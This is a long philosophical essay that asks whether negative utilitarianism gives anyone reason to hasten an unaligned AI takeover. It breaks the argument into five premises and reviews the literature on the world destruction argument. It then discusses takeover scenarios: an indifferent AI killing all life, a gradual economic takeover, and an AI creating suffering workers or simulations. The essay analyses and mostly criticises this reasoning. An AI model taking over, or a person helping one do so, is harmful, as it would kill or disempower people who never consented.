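# Negative utilitarians and the hastening of an unaligned AI takeover

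## What the worry is and the argument behind it

Negative utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering. It is a form of utilitarianism, a family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on how it changes the wellbeing of beings that can feel. Classical utilitarians put happiness and suffering on one scale, so enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. Negative utilitarians think happiness cannot make up for suffering, or that it takes a great deal of happiness to make up for a little suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart named the view in 1958, in a reply to Karl Popper, who had stressed the prevention of suffering in public policy. Smart objected that, under this view, a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do it.

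Smart's ruler was a thought experiment, but a number of AI researchers and philosophers have since argued that advanced AI could end human life. Some people worry that a negative utilitarian might want to help bring this about. If extinction ends suffering, that person would consider it good for an AI system to wipe everyone out. The worry combines moral theory, forecasts about AI and guesses about how people behave, so it helps to examine each part separately before judging it.

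### The terms

Classical and negative utilitarians can disagree about everyday choices. Suppose a residents' association can afford either a street party or a dentist for a neighbour with toothache. The party would give 200 guests one unit of happiness each, and the treatment would remove 100 units of suffering. A classical utilitarian compares 200 with 100 and votes for the party. A strict negative utilitarian, for whom only suffering counts, votes for the dentist, and would do so even with ten thousand guests, since the party relieves nobody's pain. A weaker negative utilitarian, who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness, compares 200 with 300 and also votes for the dentist, but would choose the party if there were more than 300 guests.

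The same arithmetic applies to whole worlds. If H is all the happiness in a world and S is all the suffering, a classical utilitarian ranks worlds by H − S, a weighted negative utilitarian by H − kS, with k greater than 1, and a strict one by −S alone. A world without sentient life scores zero on all three. On the strict ranking no world can score higher than zero, so even a world of unbroken happiness only ties with the empty one. With k at 3, an inhabited world ranks below the empty one if its suffering exceeds a third of its happiness. Classical utilitarians would also prefer the empty world if suffering exceeded happiness, but negative utilitarians prefer it at lower levels of suffering.

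An unaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to have. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024) similarly defines unaligned AIs as systems that do not share human preferences. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the future against human wishes. A takeover could kill everyone, leave some humans alive without power, or fill the world with new minds, and these outcomes contain very different amounts of suffering.

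An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering so far. The scale comes mostly from the number of minds the future could hold. The energy of a single star could support 10^25 minds, according to published estimates. If one in a billion of them lived in torment, that would be 10^16 beings, more than a million for every human now alive. Someone might want humanity gone so that it never spreads suffering through space, but s-risks are also a reason not to hasten an AI takeover, because the AI might spread that suffering itself.

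### The argument in five premises

Hastening means acting to make an unaligned AI takeover earlier or more likely. People who mention the argument for it tend to compress it into a sentence or two. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. A world without sentient life is better than a world with suffering in it.
2. This gives a person a duty to bring a world without sentient life about.
3. An unaligned AI takeover would bring it about.
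4. Hastening a takeover would lower expected suffering.
5. No stronger reason speaks against hastening it.

If all five hold, anyone who can hasten a takeover ought to do so, but the conclusion depends on every one of them.

**Premise 1** follows directly from strict negative utilitarianism, and critics often illustrate how strong it is. One imagines a button that annihilates all life. If nobody presses it, billions of people will enjoy billions of years of happiness, but someone will feel one faint, momentary itch. A strict negative utilitarian seems committed to pressing it. On weaker versions of the theory, the premise depends on a guess about how much suffering the future holds. People who aren't negative utilitarians can also reach something close to premise 1. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people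 who try to do the most good they can with limited resources), lists negative utilitarianism and s-risks as separate arguments. The s-risk argument requires only that future suffering might outweigh whatever is good about existence.

Premise 1 is about all sentient life, not just humans. Wild animals suffer too, so an event that killed every human but left the forests and oceans alone wouldn't produce the world the premise describes. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* makes the value of preventing human extinction depend on how humanity goes extinct, and treats the end of all life on Earth as a separate case.

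**Premise 2** moves from what would be better to what a person must do. Utilitarians accept this move because they think the right act is the one with the best outcome, but many other people don't. The philosopher David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm and that human extinction would be an improvement, but he accepts extinction only through people choosing not to have children. He therefore holds something close to premise 1 but rejects premise 2 where killing is involved.

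Premise 3 is a forecast, and some people who work on AI risk believe a good part of it. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on LessWrong (a forum about rationality and AI), sets out to explain why an AI truly indifferent to sentient life would destroy all of it that originated on Earth. The usual reasoning is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, living things are made of matter and depend on energy, and an AI that cares nothing for them has no reason to leave them their share. The post is meant as a warning, but a negative utilitarian with the hastening argument in mind would read it as support. However, the forecast covers only life that already exists, and premise 3 also requires that the AI create no suffering minds afterwards.

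**Premise 4** looks like a repetition of premise 3, but it can fail when premise 3 is nearly always true. Let p be the probability of an unaligned takeover, A the suffering to expect if one happens and B the suffering to expect if none does. Expected suffering is then

pA + (1 − p)B

and raising p by a small amount d changes the total by d(A − B). So making a takeover more likely lowers expected suffering only if A is smaller than B. Now put in some invented numbers. A future without a takeover holds 100 units of suffering. Of every hundred possible takeovers, 95 end all suffering and five produce 10,000 units each. A is then 500, five times B, and hastening makes things worse by the negative utilitarian's own measure, although nineteen takeovers in twenty go exactly as premise 3 predicts. Bringing forward a takeover that would have happened anyway has a slightly different balance. It cuts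 off the suffering of the years in between, and against that stands any change for the worse in A that comes from the rush.

**Premise 5** covers all the remaining considerations: the rights of people who want to live, the chance that negative utilitarianism is false, the importance of keeping peace with people who hold other values, and the effect on work to reduce suffering if its supporters become known as a danger to everyone else. A strict consequentialist can give weight to some of these only for their effects on suffering, but that weight need not be small.

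### Two questions that people run together

Whether someone will act on the argument depends on what particular people believe, what they can bring themselves to do and what means they have. This is a separate question from whether the argument's premises are true and its conclusion follows from them.

Someone may still act on the argument after it has been refuted, either because they never came across the refutation or because they read it and disagreed. Premises 3 and 4 are especially open to disagreement, even among careful reasoners, because they rest on probabilities that nobody can measure. In the example above, if the chance of a hellish takeover is put at one in a thousand instead of one in twenty, A falls to 10, well below the 100 units of a future without a takeover, and the same formula favours hastening.

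The risk also grows with the number of people who consider the question. If a thousand people with some ability to influence AI development each think it through alone, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of wrongly deciding that hastening a takeover is right, the chance that at least one of them decides so is about 86%. This overstates the danger, since people talk to each other and someone who decides that hastening is right may well not act on it. Even so, a refutation that persuades nearly everyone may not be enough.

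People also don't automatically act on conclusions they find persuasive. In the comments under *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, someone asked an anti-natalist (a person who holds that being born is a harm) whether they would press a button that painlessly and permanently stopped all life in the universe. The anti-natalist asked in return whether the questioner would press a classical utilitarian's button, which would clear the universe to make room for the greatest possible pleasure. The questioner said no, out of humility, and would first consult as many philosophers as possible. But the questioner might well press it if alone in the universe with a few like-minded people and reasonably sure that the button worked. Doubt and the existence of people who would object held the questioner back. These don't refute the theory, and they wouldn't restrain someone with more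 confidence and less regard for others. The questioner was the only person in the exchange who admitted to being tempted, and the temptation was to press the classical utilitarian's button.

### Where people have voiced the worry

The plainest statement of the worry as a matter of security comes from a LessWrong commenter who claimed some practical experience in genetic engineering. This commenter called negative utilitarianism dangerous to their own values wherever one person has far more power than others. They valued life and experience much more than they minded suffering, and would prefer a world of people who suffer moderately to a world with no people. They feared a brilliant negative utilitarian with dangerous means and no interest in anyone's consent. They thought a billionaire or an unusually able scientist might be powerful enough, without being the all-powerful ruler Smart imagined.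 The commenter mentioned AI only as a tool that would make such a person more capable, and did not discuss an AI takeover.

The AI version appears mainly in comments and passing remarks. In another LessWrong exchange, one participant argued that, given how much suffering the world contains, a negative utilitarian should approve of building a paperclipper, provided it was easy enough. A paperclipper is the stock example of an unaligned AI, a system whose only goal is to turn everything into paperclips. The other participant replied that an AI faithful to the theory would do better to keep people alive and adjust their brains so that nothing ever frustrated them. The first conceded that this might be so, but said that paperclips would still be better than the present world under the theory, and that this was reason enough to reject it. The exchange contains most of the argument for hastening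 a takeover, but the participants were using that argument to test negative utilitarianism, and neither suggested that anyone might actually build a paperclipper.

In April 2026, LessWrong's *Negative Utilitarianism* page listed only five posts, none of them about hastening a takeover. The first was a 2019 question thread about why readers reject the view. One commenter came close to the argument for hastening a takeover, writing that if a strict negative utilitarian is confident enough that an AI will be unaligned, resource-hungry and without parts that suffer, then nothing anyone loves about life counts against building it. A defender of negative utilitarianism replied that superweapon research was not an obvious priority for people who want to reduce suffering, but put off explaining why.

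The opposite fear sometimes appears on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* expresses fear that extinction might be right and that people who work to prevent it might be doing enormous harm, and asks for research to find out. Several replies pointed out that most suffering-focused writers don't endorse bringing extinction about. One commenter speculated that the logic, taken to its extreme, might call for destroying the universe, perhaps by "purposefully paperclipping", and admitted to not knowing what to do with the thought. Even this speculation required humanity to survive until its science was good enough to destroy the universe completely, which is an argument against haste.

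All of this is thin evidence about the threat. It shows that the idea is easy to come up with, and that people who raise it mostly do so to criticise negative utilitarianism. It is little help in estimating how many people find the idea attractive, since anyone who seriously meant to act on it would have good reason to keep quiet. The underlying moral view does appeal to some people, though finding it appealing is a long way from wanting an AI to kill everyone. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* quotes a passage in which the philosopher Toby Ord addresses his critical essay to readers "tempted by NU".

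*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, gives a fuller and more recent account of a related worry. It calls utilitarian influence at AI companies an "insider threat". It is about total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing and might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. It grants that perhaps none of them endorse extinction, and says the danger lies in choices where human survival competes with a larger total of wellbeing. Negative utilitarians might likewise accept a risk of an outcome they would never aim for. But the two groups have very different goals. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* explains that, for a total utilitarian, it matters little in itself whether AIs share human preferences, as long as they count morally and get what they want. A takeover by an AI that felt nothing would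 therefore be a disaster by total utilitarian standards, yet that is the only kind of takeover for which the hastening argument works.

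## Whether negative utilitarianism tells anyone to end the world

Philosophers were arguing about premises 1 and 2 long before anyone connected them with AI. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the dispute to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised an objection to his own moral theory in 1955. Hedenius believed that some evils are so bad that no good can make up for them, and he noticed that someone able to kill everyone would then seem to have a duty to do it. Knutsson calls this objection the world destruction argument. R. N. Smart's English version followed in 1958.

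### Smart's ruler and what came after

Smart's conclusion about the ruler rests on the premise that everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying of natural causes, so killing them all painlessly is sure to reduce suffering. Smart then applied the same reasoning to single murders. A painless killing would spare the victim years of toothache and illness. The family would grieve, but Smart thought a negative utilitarian would have to call their grief irrational because the victim had escaped so much suffering. A general permission to kill might bring chaos, but the state could issue licences. The objection therefore applies even without a doomsday weapon, wherever a death causes less suffering than it prevents.

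Popper paired the reduction of suffering with two other principles, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. A ruler who kills everyone for their own good seems to violate both. Smart answered that tyranny is wrong because of the misery it causes in the long run, and that there would be no later misery if the weapon killed everyone. He also thought that anyone who took reducing suffering seriously would override the two principles even if they didn't depend on it. This last argument is weak, because a person can hold all three principles without always giving the same one priority. People who want to reduce suffering but refuse to kill for it do something like this.

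Popper was probably never a negative utilitarian. Ord reports in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that Popper accepted that Smart's conclusion follows if "minimise suffering" is the test of right action, but said he had meant the principle only as a rule of thumb for public policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering, in its critique of Ord's essay, disputes the limit to public policy because Popper called the fight against suffering a duty, and it finds nothing in the passages Ord cites that confines this duty to governments. Ord and the Center agree that Popper wasn't a utilitarian of any kind. R. N. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, used the world destruction argument in 1973, but later wrote that charitable readers shouldn't take Popper for a negative utilitarian in his brother's sense.

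Ord published his essay in 2013 for friends in effective altruism who had started to call themselves negative utilitarians. He wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even by violence, and that as far as he knew no mainstream philosopher had ever supported the theory. Knutsson (2016) criticised the essay for making strong claims without enough caveats, and named several academics who had endorsed negative utilitarianism or a similar view, including Thomas Metzinger, Clark Wolf and J. W. N. Watkins. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist count themselves as members of the negative utilitarian family but also endorse the world destruction argument. These positions are consistent because the two favour a weak version of the theory, and the argument works much better against some versions than others.

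### Four versions on one island

Ord distinguishes the versions by how much happiness counts in each. He places two between the strict version, which he calls absolute, and the weak one, which only gives suffering extra weight. Lexical negative utilitarians value happiness, but believe that no amount of it can make up for even the slightest suffering. They rank worlds by suffering and use happiness only to break ties, much as a dictionary uses the second letter to order words only when the first letters match. Lexical-threshold negative utilitarians believe happiness can make up for mild suffering, but not for suffering beyond some level.

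Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo live alone on an island and affect nobody else. Over the rest of their lives, Ada can expect 50 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, Ben 40 and 10, and Cleo 10 and 15. That makes 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering. In this example, the threshold is 20 units of suffering in a single life, and happiness and suffering count equally below it. The weak version gives suffering three times the weight of happiness. The table compares an empty island with the island as described and with three variations. In one, nobody suffers. In another, an illness raises Cleo's suffering from 15 to 25. In the last, Cleo is ill but Ada and Ben become so happy that total happiness reaches 1,000.

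| Version | Nobody suffers (happiness 100, suffering 0) | As it is (100, 30) | Cleo ill (100, 40) | Cleo ill, the others very happy (1,000, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Tie | Empty is better | Empty is better | Empty is better |
| Lexical | Inhabited is better | Empty is better | Empty is better | Empty is better |
| Lexical threshold | Inhabited is better | Inhabited is better (+70) | Empty is better | Empty is better |
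| Weak | Inhabited is better (+100) | Inhabited is better (+10) | Empty is better (−20) | Inhabited is better (+880) |

Only the strict version ranks the empty island best, or joint best, in all four cases. A lexical negative utilitarian would prefer the inhabited island where nobody suffers, but real populations always contain some suffering, so in practice the two versions agree. On the lexical-threshold version, Cleo's illness makes the empty island better, however happy Ada and Ben are. Defenders of this version tend to set the threshold at torture or comparable agony. Someone endures that every day, so they too would rank an empty Earth above the present one.

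Weak negative utilitarians have to work out how much happiness and suffering there is, and they can disagree about the answer. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Against negative utilitarianism* pointed out that people who weight suffering heavily enough tend to act like supporters of the stricter versions. The commenter expected them to be extremely pessimistic about humanity's future for the same reason.

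However, ranking an empty island above the present one doesn't by itself create a duty to empty it, because utilitarians have to compare all the acts open to them. If somebody could cure Cleo, a lexical-threshold negative utilitarian should choose the cure over emptying the island, since the island would then score 70 and an empty one would score zero. A weak negative utilitarian would also choose the cure. Strict and lexical negative utilitarians would still prefer the empty island, because 30 units of suffering would remain after the cure. For them, premise 1 therefore leads fairly directly to premise 2, provided someone can empty the island without causing more suffering elsewhere. The others also need to believe that gentler means can't reduce suffering enough.

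### Objections to each version

Premise 1 can only be as plausible as the version of negative utilitarianism behind it, and Ord has an objection to each. Against the strict version, he imagines a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, that is about to lose nearly all its happiness. Its people will be left with muzak and potatoes as their only mild pleasures. A strict negative utilitarian who could prevent this would have no reason to do so. Lexical negative utilitarians would prevent it, but Ord gives a case where they would have to cause the same loss. They would have to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes if that were the only way to keep one inhabitant from pricking a thumb while smelling a rose, even though that inhabitant would be worse off too.

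The lexical-threshold version escapes both examples, since a pricked thumb lies far below any sensible threshold, but the threshold itself causes a problem. *Against negative utilitarianism* illustrates this with headaches. Suppose one person has a headache as bad as torture, at 100,000 units of pain. Five headaches of 99,999 units are presumably worse than that one, and 25 of 99,998 are worse again. Repeating this step, with slightly milder headaches for five times as many people each time, eventually leads to an enormous number of ordinary headaches that are together worse than torture. Happiness can make up for an ordinary headache on this version, so it seems that enough happiness should make up for all of them, and therefore for torture. To avoid this conclusion, the lexical-threshold negative utilitarian has to reject at least one step. With a threshold at 10,000 units, for example,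 it would be better for any number of people to suffer 9,999 units each than for one person to suffer 10,001.

Defenders have some possible replies. Knutsson suggested in response to Ord that the total value of happiness might have a ceiling, say a million units, so that no amount of it could match two million units of suffering. Others say that the border between mild and extreme suffering is blurred, so no particular step is the one to reject. The post answers that if every step makes things worse, it doesn't matter whether anyone can locate the border. This seems right, but rejecting a step is easier to accept than the strict or lexical version, and Ord himself can imagine someone doing it.

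He objects to the weak version because nobody knows what "three times the weight" means without a common unit for happiness and suffering. The best unit he can find is how much each contributes to a person's wellbeing. But suppose everyone would gladly accept five units of suffering for ten of happiness. A weak negative utilitarian who weights suffering three to one scores this trade as 10 − 15 = −5 and has to prevent it, even though it would make every person better off by the theory's own measure.

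These examples all assume that losing happiness is a real loss, which Knutsson denies. He thinks experiences can be bad for someone but never good in themselves, only less bad than what the person would otherwise have had. When he examines his own best moments, including major achievements, he mostly finds relief. If he is right, the people with muzak and potatoes have lost nothing that matters, as long as they don't mind. Most people would say they have had experiences that were better than neutral, and Knutsson doesn't claim that they have misremembered. He thinks the disagreement comes down to how to classify an experience, and admits he isn't sure what more anyone could say. He gives people who don't share his judgement little reason to adopt it.

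### The replacement argument

Even if these objections don't refute negative utilitarianism, the world destruction argument might still be a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism. In his paper, Knutsson argues that it isn't. He doesn't deny that a negative utilitarian could be obliged to kill everyone, but he claims that a classical utilitarian could be too, in circumstances at least as disturbing.

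He takes his main example from the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who observed in 1984 that many philosophers rejected total utilitarianism partly because of what he called the replacement argument. A classical utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people, who wouldn't otherwise have lived, take their place. If the newcomers are happier in total, the killing becomes a duty. On the island, Ada, Ben and Cleo in their original state have 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, for a score of 70. Suppose someone could painlessly kill them and replace them with newcomers who have 120 units of happiness and 49 of suffering, for a score of 71. A classical utilitarian should make the replacement. A strict negative utilitarian should leave the three alone if replacing them is the only alternative, since suffering would rise from 30 to 49.

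Knutsson describes other cases for both views. Negative utilitarians would have to end a paradise in which someone might still suffer mildly and briefly. Classical utilitarians would have to end a paradise with no suffering at all if they could put a slightly better one in its place. They would also have to kill everyone without replacing them if the future held more suffering than happiness. According to Knutsson, philosophers have barely mentioned the replacement argument since 1984, but they keep citing the world destruction argument.

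Knutsson then asks whether any of the usual utilitarian replies to such examples works better for classical utilitarianism. Some utilitarians accept the killing and argue that it would be less terrible than it sounds. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, for example, has written warmly about a future in which blissful robots replace us, though Knutsson notes that he may have a peaceful and gradual handover in mind. Negative utilitarians can point to how badly most sentient beings fare. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10 and gave caged hens −8 and −7. He also thinks people find killing easiest to accept when it prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down an animal in agony or a police officer shoots an attacker, and that killing people to make room for happier ones lacks this justification. This is the most persuasive part of his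 case, but the killing in his examples either ends the agony of the one killed or protects innocent people, whereas Smart's ruler kills billions of innocent people who want to live.

Another common reply is that killing everyone would never actually be the best option. Knutsson finds considerations for and against this reply under both theories, including strong practical reasons for either kind of utilitarian to compromise with everyone else. He concludes that killing everyone is about equally likely under either theory to be the best option anyone ever has.

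Utilitarians can also say that a good person would develop a character that rules out mass killing, since people who calculate the consequences of each act tend to do worse than people with decent habits. Knutsson objects that the killing would still be right by the utilitarian standard if it led to the best result, even if no decent person could bring themselves to do it. It might also be best for a few people, such as presidents or dictators, to have a character that allows exceptions when the stakes are enormous. A negative utilitarian can also recommend the same decent habits.

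Some critics still think that classical utilitarianism does better than negative utilitarianism here. R. N. Smart believed that classical utilitarians can object to the happiness that the ruler would destroy. J. J. C. Smart thought that a classical utilitarian would blow up the world only after concluding that life is mostly misery. Both remarks are about killing without replacement, so they don't apply to Jamieson's case. A stronger reply is that the classical utilitarian case for killing depends on far more, because someone must be able to produce happier beings as well as kill the existing ones, whereas R. N. Smart's ruler needs only the weapon. Knutsson answers that nobody has explained how to count the scenarios in which each theory requires killing. He also doubts that killing without replacement is more realistic than killing with replacement, because one of the most feasible causes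 of extinction is AI, which could go on to create vast numbers of new sentient beings.

These answers are only partly convincing. Nobody today can produce the happier replacements, so a classical utilitarian who expects the future to be good has no reason to want everyone dead tomorrow, while a strict negative utilitarian has to look for a reason against it in the practical consequences. The parity between the theories therefore seems to hold better in principle than in present circumstances. It also doesn't answer people who reject utilitarianism altogether, since they can count both arguments as evidence against both theories.

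### Gustafsson's search for a one-sided counterexample

In *Against negative utilitarianism*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) accepts much of Knutsson's point. He grants that many well-known objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, so they are little help in choosing between the two. He wants a case that counts only against negative utilitarianism. In his main example, the same people live for the same length of time whatever one chooses. Either each of them has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick, or one of them has a century of torture while everyone else has a century of neither pleasure nor pain.

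Suppose that a century of torture is as bad as ten billion pinpricks, and that 20 billion people could each live in bliss apart from one pinprick. A negative utilitarian who simply adds up pain has to choose a century of torture for one person instead, because that halves the total. Letting happiness break ties doesn't help, because the totals differ. Gustafsson argues that the blissful option wins on almost any other standard. Nearly everyone would prefer it for themselves, it is more equal, the worst-off person does better and nobody is tortured. A classical utilitarian would also choose it.

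In its *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, the Center for Reducing Suffering first argues that the objection applies only to some negative utilitarians. Anyone who thinks that torture is worse than any number of pinpricks, as many lexical-threshold negative utilitarians do, can choose the bliss. The Center adds that classical utilitarians get this case right only because of the bliss. If everyone instead had a neutral century and a pinprick, classical utilitarians would also have to choose the torture.

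It then presents cases against classical utilitarianism as just as bad or worse. In one, everyone can have a neutral century followed by a tiny pain. The alternative is a century of torture for one person, while everyone else gets fifty years of tiny pains, fifty years of equally intense tiny pleasures, and two more tiny pleasures at the end. On the classical count, everyone except the tortured person gains three units, going from −1 to +2. If the torture is again as bad as ten billion tiny pains, the classical utilitarian has to choose it once there are more than about 3.3 billion people. In a harsher case, everyone could have a neutral century, but the classical utilitarian chooses a century of torture for one person and fifty years of it for everyone else, because the others also get fifty years of matching pleasure and one extra tiny pleasure, which together outweigh the torture.

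Gustafsson had anticipated something like the milder case in a footnote. He wrote that if the tiny pleasures are as intense as the tiny pains, most people should be glad of the trade, and anyone who feels otherwise is probably imagining pleasures that are too faint. The Center objects that this assumes what classical utilitarians need to prove. It also denies that everyone would prefer Gustafsson's blissful option, since Epicureans and many Buddhists consider a life without pain at least as good as a blissful life with a pinprick. For the harsher case, it cites an informal survey of 99 people, about 45% of whom said they wouldn't accept one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years.

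The survey is too small and informal to settle much, though it seems safe to say that few people would agree to fifty years of torture. The Center has probably shown that classical utilitarians face cases as hard to accept as Gustafsson's. But it hasn't made his case any easier for a strict negative utilitarian who adds up all pain on one scale, and the views it recommends instead give priority to extreme suffering. Gustafsson has a separate example for those views, which raises largely the same dispute as the headaches. In it, the lexical view prefers a century of almost-severe pain for everyone to a century of bliss for everyone with one brief pain that only just counts as severe. The Center replies that classical utilitarians also draw a sharp line, between no pain and barely perceptible pain, and that one can give priority to extreme suffering without a sharp line.

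Nobody kills anybody in these examples. They make the strict version, and therefore premise 1, harder to believe, but they don't help to decide whether someone who believes premise 1 should act on it.

### Judging extinction good and killing wrong

"Human extinction" can refer to the process of going extinct, in which the last people die, or to the state of being extinct that follows. Some philosophers think extinction is bad only if people suffer or die before their time in the process. Others think the state is bad as well, because of all the happiness, knowledge and art that would never exist. Pro-extinctionists think the state would be better than our continued existence, but most still consider it very bad for people to suffer or die against their will in the process.

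The differences show up in how each group would judge the ways a superintelligent AI might cause extinction. If it killed everyone violently, all three groups would call this terrible, though a pro-extinctionist would think that things had improved once it was over. If it convinced everyone by honest argument to stop having children, people who judge only the process would not object, people who mourn the lost future would still see a tragedy, and pro-extinctionists would welcome it. A sudden and painless killing is harder to judge. Many people think that death harms the person who dies even if it doesn't hurt, so they can condemn the killing for that reason, but a strict negative utilitarian can't.

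The distinction doesn't forbid anything by itself. Someone who adds up outcomes could agree that a violent extinction is horrible and still think it is justified by the empty world afterwards. Ruling this out requires a side constraint, which is a limit on what a person may do even when breaking it would lead to a better outcome. A side constraint against killing, for example, forbids murdering one person even to stop five other murders. Someone who accepts it can rank worlds exactly as a strict negative utilitarian does and still refuse to kill anyone. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that philosophers have often combined a special concern for suffering with values that would forbid destroying the world. Such people hold a suffering-focused view, but they aren't negative utilitarians, because they don't think the right act is always the one that leads to the least suffering.

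Many people who accept side constraints think they can be overridden when enough is at stake, for instance if killing one person would save a million. Anyone who expects suffering on an astronomical scale will think a great deal is at stake. Side constraints are therefore most reliable at restraining people who treat them as absolute or who doubt their own forecasts.

Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to build a limit of this kind into negative utilitarianism. He wants to reduce the frustration of needs and recognises two as fundamental, the need not to suffer and the need to run one's own life. He considers it equally bad to frustrate either. Instead of adding up suffering, he asks whether something frustrates a person's fundamental needs and, if so, whether that person can make their own decisions and accepts it. If they accept it, nobody has a duty to step in. If they don't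 accept it and can't avoid it alone, others have a provisional duty to help. But if helping would frustrate other people's fundamental needs, the calculation stops and one has to decide the case on wider grounds, such as common sense and proportion.

Häyry applies this to a big red button that would make humanity vanish in an instant. Staying alive continues to frustrate people's needs, but humanity can accept that, in which case nobody has a duty to press the button. In his view, people who disagree may end their own lives, but not the lives of those who want to go on. He would consider it rational for humanity to die out by unanimous choice, but he doesn't think it has a moral duty to do so. He is more cautious about animals. They don't choose between life and death as humans do, but they generally try to survive, and he thinks people should allow that this may amount to a will of their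 own.

Adding autonomy to the list of things to minimise wouldn't be enough to rule out pressing the button. The button would frustrate the will of about eight billion people once. If humanity survives, far more people than that may have their will frustrated over the coming centuries, so someone who only counted frustrations might still press it. Häyry's answer depends on asking for acceptance and on stopping the calculation when needs conflict, a rule he openly describes as a side constraint. A critic could say that future sufferers haven't accepted anything. Their needs would then conflict with the needs of everyone the button would kill, and Häyry's procedure would leave the matter to wider judgement. The procedure therefore doesn't produce a duty to press the button, though it doesn't strictly rule one out.

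Hastening an AI takeover is less direct than pressing a button, because it raises the chance that something else will do the killing. People who hold a rule against killing with their own hands generally apply it to deadly risks as well, and would condemn a person who loosened the bolts on a bridge in the hope that it would collapse. Someone who reads the rule narrowly might still think that acting indirectly gets around it. But acting indirectly doesn't help with consent, since the people on the bridge haven't agreed to the risk.

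## Whether an AI takeover would end suffering

Someone who accepts premises 1 and 2, and accepts no limit on killing, still needs premise 3, that an unaligned AI takeover would bring about a world without sentient life. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) explains what may be wrong with the familiar story in which a rogue AI kills everything on Earth, then mines other planets and kills whatever lives there, until nothing remains that can suffer. Tomasik, who himself cares about reducing suffering, expects such an AI to replace biological life with "a bounty of digital life", some of which could suffer.

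### Takeover, extinction and the end of sentience

Premise 3 conflates an AI takeover, human extinction and the end of sentience. An AI could take over without killing all humans, and plenty of sentient life could remain if humans did go extinct. Sentience ends only when no sentient beings remain and no more will be created.

Tomasik thinks a takeover might well be gradual. Machines could become valuable trading partners, then put humans out of business, and gain political power as their wealth grew. He compares this to the rise of the United States after the Second World War, when it gained enormous influence over other countries but didn't kill everyone in them. He also says AIs that didn't need to trade could take over faster, which he thinks would be more like the European slaughter of Native Americans. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical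 Suffering*, use the term "value extinction" for a future in which some form of humanity survives but an AI runs everything by values that all present-day people would find worthless. People in such a future could live comfortably or miserably.

If humans do die out, the amount of suffering afterwards depends on what else dies and on what the AI makes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) makes this point against people who talk as if extinction and utopia were the only possible futures. An AI that took the planet apart for materials would kill the wild animals along with the humans, but might then run billions of sentient machines. Premise 3 holds only if the AI destroys all biological life and neither contains nor creates anything able to suffer.

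An AI that ends human life without creating new minds may be unlikely. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) finds it hard to see how a paperclipper without general intelligence could wipe out humanity. But a generally intelligent one would do science, perhaps on sentient creatures, and would need engineers and robots to design and run its factories, mines and power plants. The abilities that would let an AI end human life are therefore much the same as those that might lead it to create new minds. Very capable machines might feel nothing, so this doesn't prove that a deadly AI would create sentient minds, but nobody can assume that it would leave the world without them.

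A strict negative utilitarian also wouldn't be satisfied if most of the beings an AI created were content. Sotala and Gloor separate futures in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones from futures in which only a small fraction of an enormous population suffers terribly. A classical utilitarian might accept the second kind of future because everyone else's happiness could outweigh that suffering. A strict negative utilitarian would consider both kinds worse than the world described in premise 3.

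### Wild animals

We can be most certain of the sufferers that already exist. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, cite estimates that for every human there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Many of the smaller species have far more young than can survive, and most of these young die painful deaths soon after birth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider it very unclear whether the average wild animal's life contains more bad than good, but strict negative utilitarians don't need to settle this because they count only the bad.

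These animals would survive a takeover if the AI had little use for the land and sea they live in. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think humanity's main effect on wild animals so far has been to shrink their populations by destroying habitats. If people disappeared and the habitats grew back, animal numbers could rise, and humans, the one species that might have learned to help them, would be gone. Evolution could also produce another technological species in the hundreds of millions of years Earth has left.

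The claim that vertebrates feel pain is hardly speculative. Sotala and Gloor cite a committee of the US National Research Council that considered all vertebrates capable of it, though insects are a much harder case. The AI's behaviour is speculative. An AI that wiped out humanity to gain resources would have the same reason to wipe out the animals, which would die anyway if it blocked out the Sun. It might keep a few specimens for study. The possibility that wildlife would survive is therefore a strong objection to premise 3 only if the AI's goals are modest or local.

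### Workers and simulated minds

An AI that does kill the animals might still build things that suffer. Pain makes an animal that burns itself pull away and avoid fire afterwards. Sotala and Gloor suggest that evolution may have arrived at pain because it is the simplest way to produce this behaviour. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might use pain for the same reason when it builds robots or software agents to work for it. Parts of a larger program that suffer while doing their job are known as suffering subroutines. Empathy sometimes restrains people who cause suffering, and humans evolved it partly because they raise children and depend on each other. An AI in sole control would not have this history or need its workers' goodwill.

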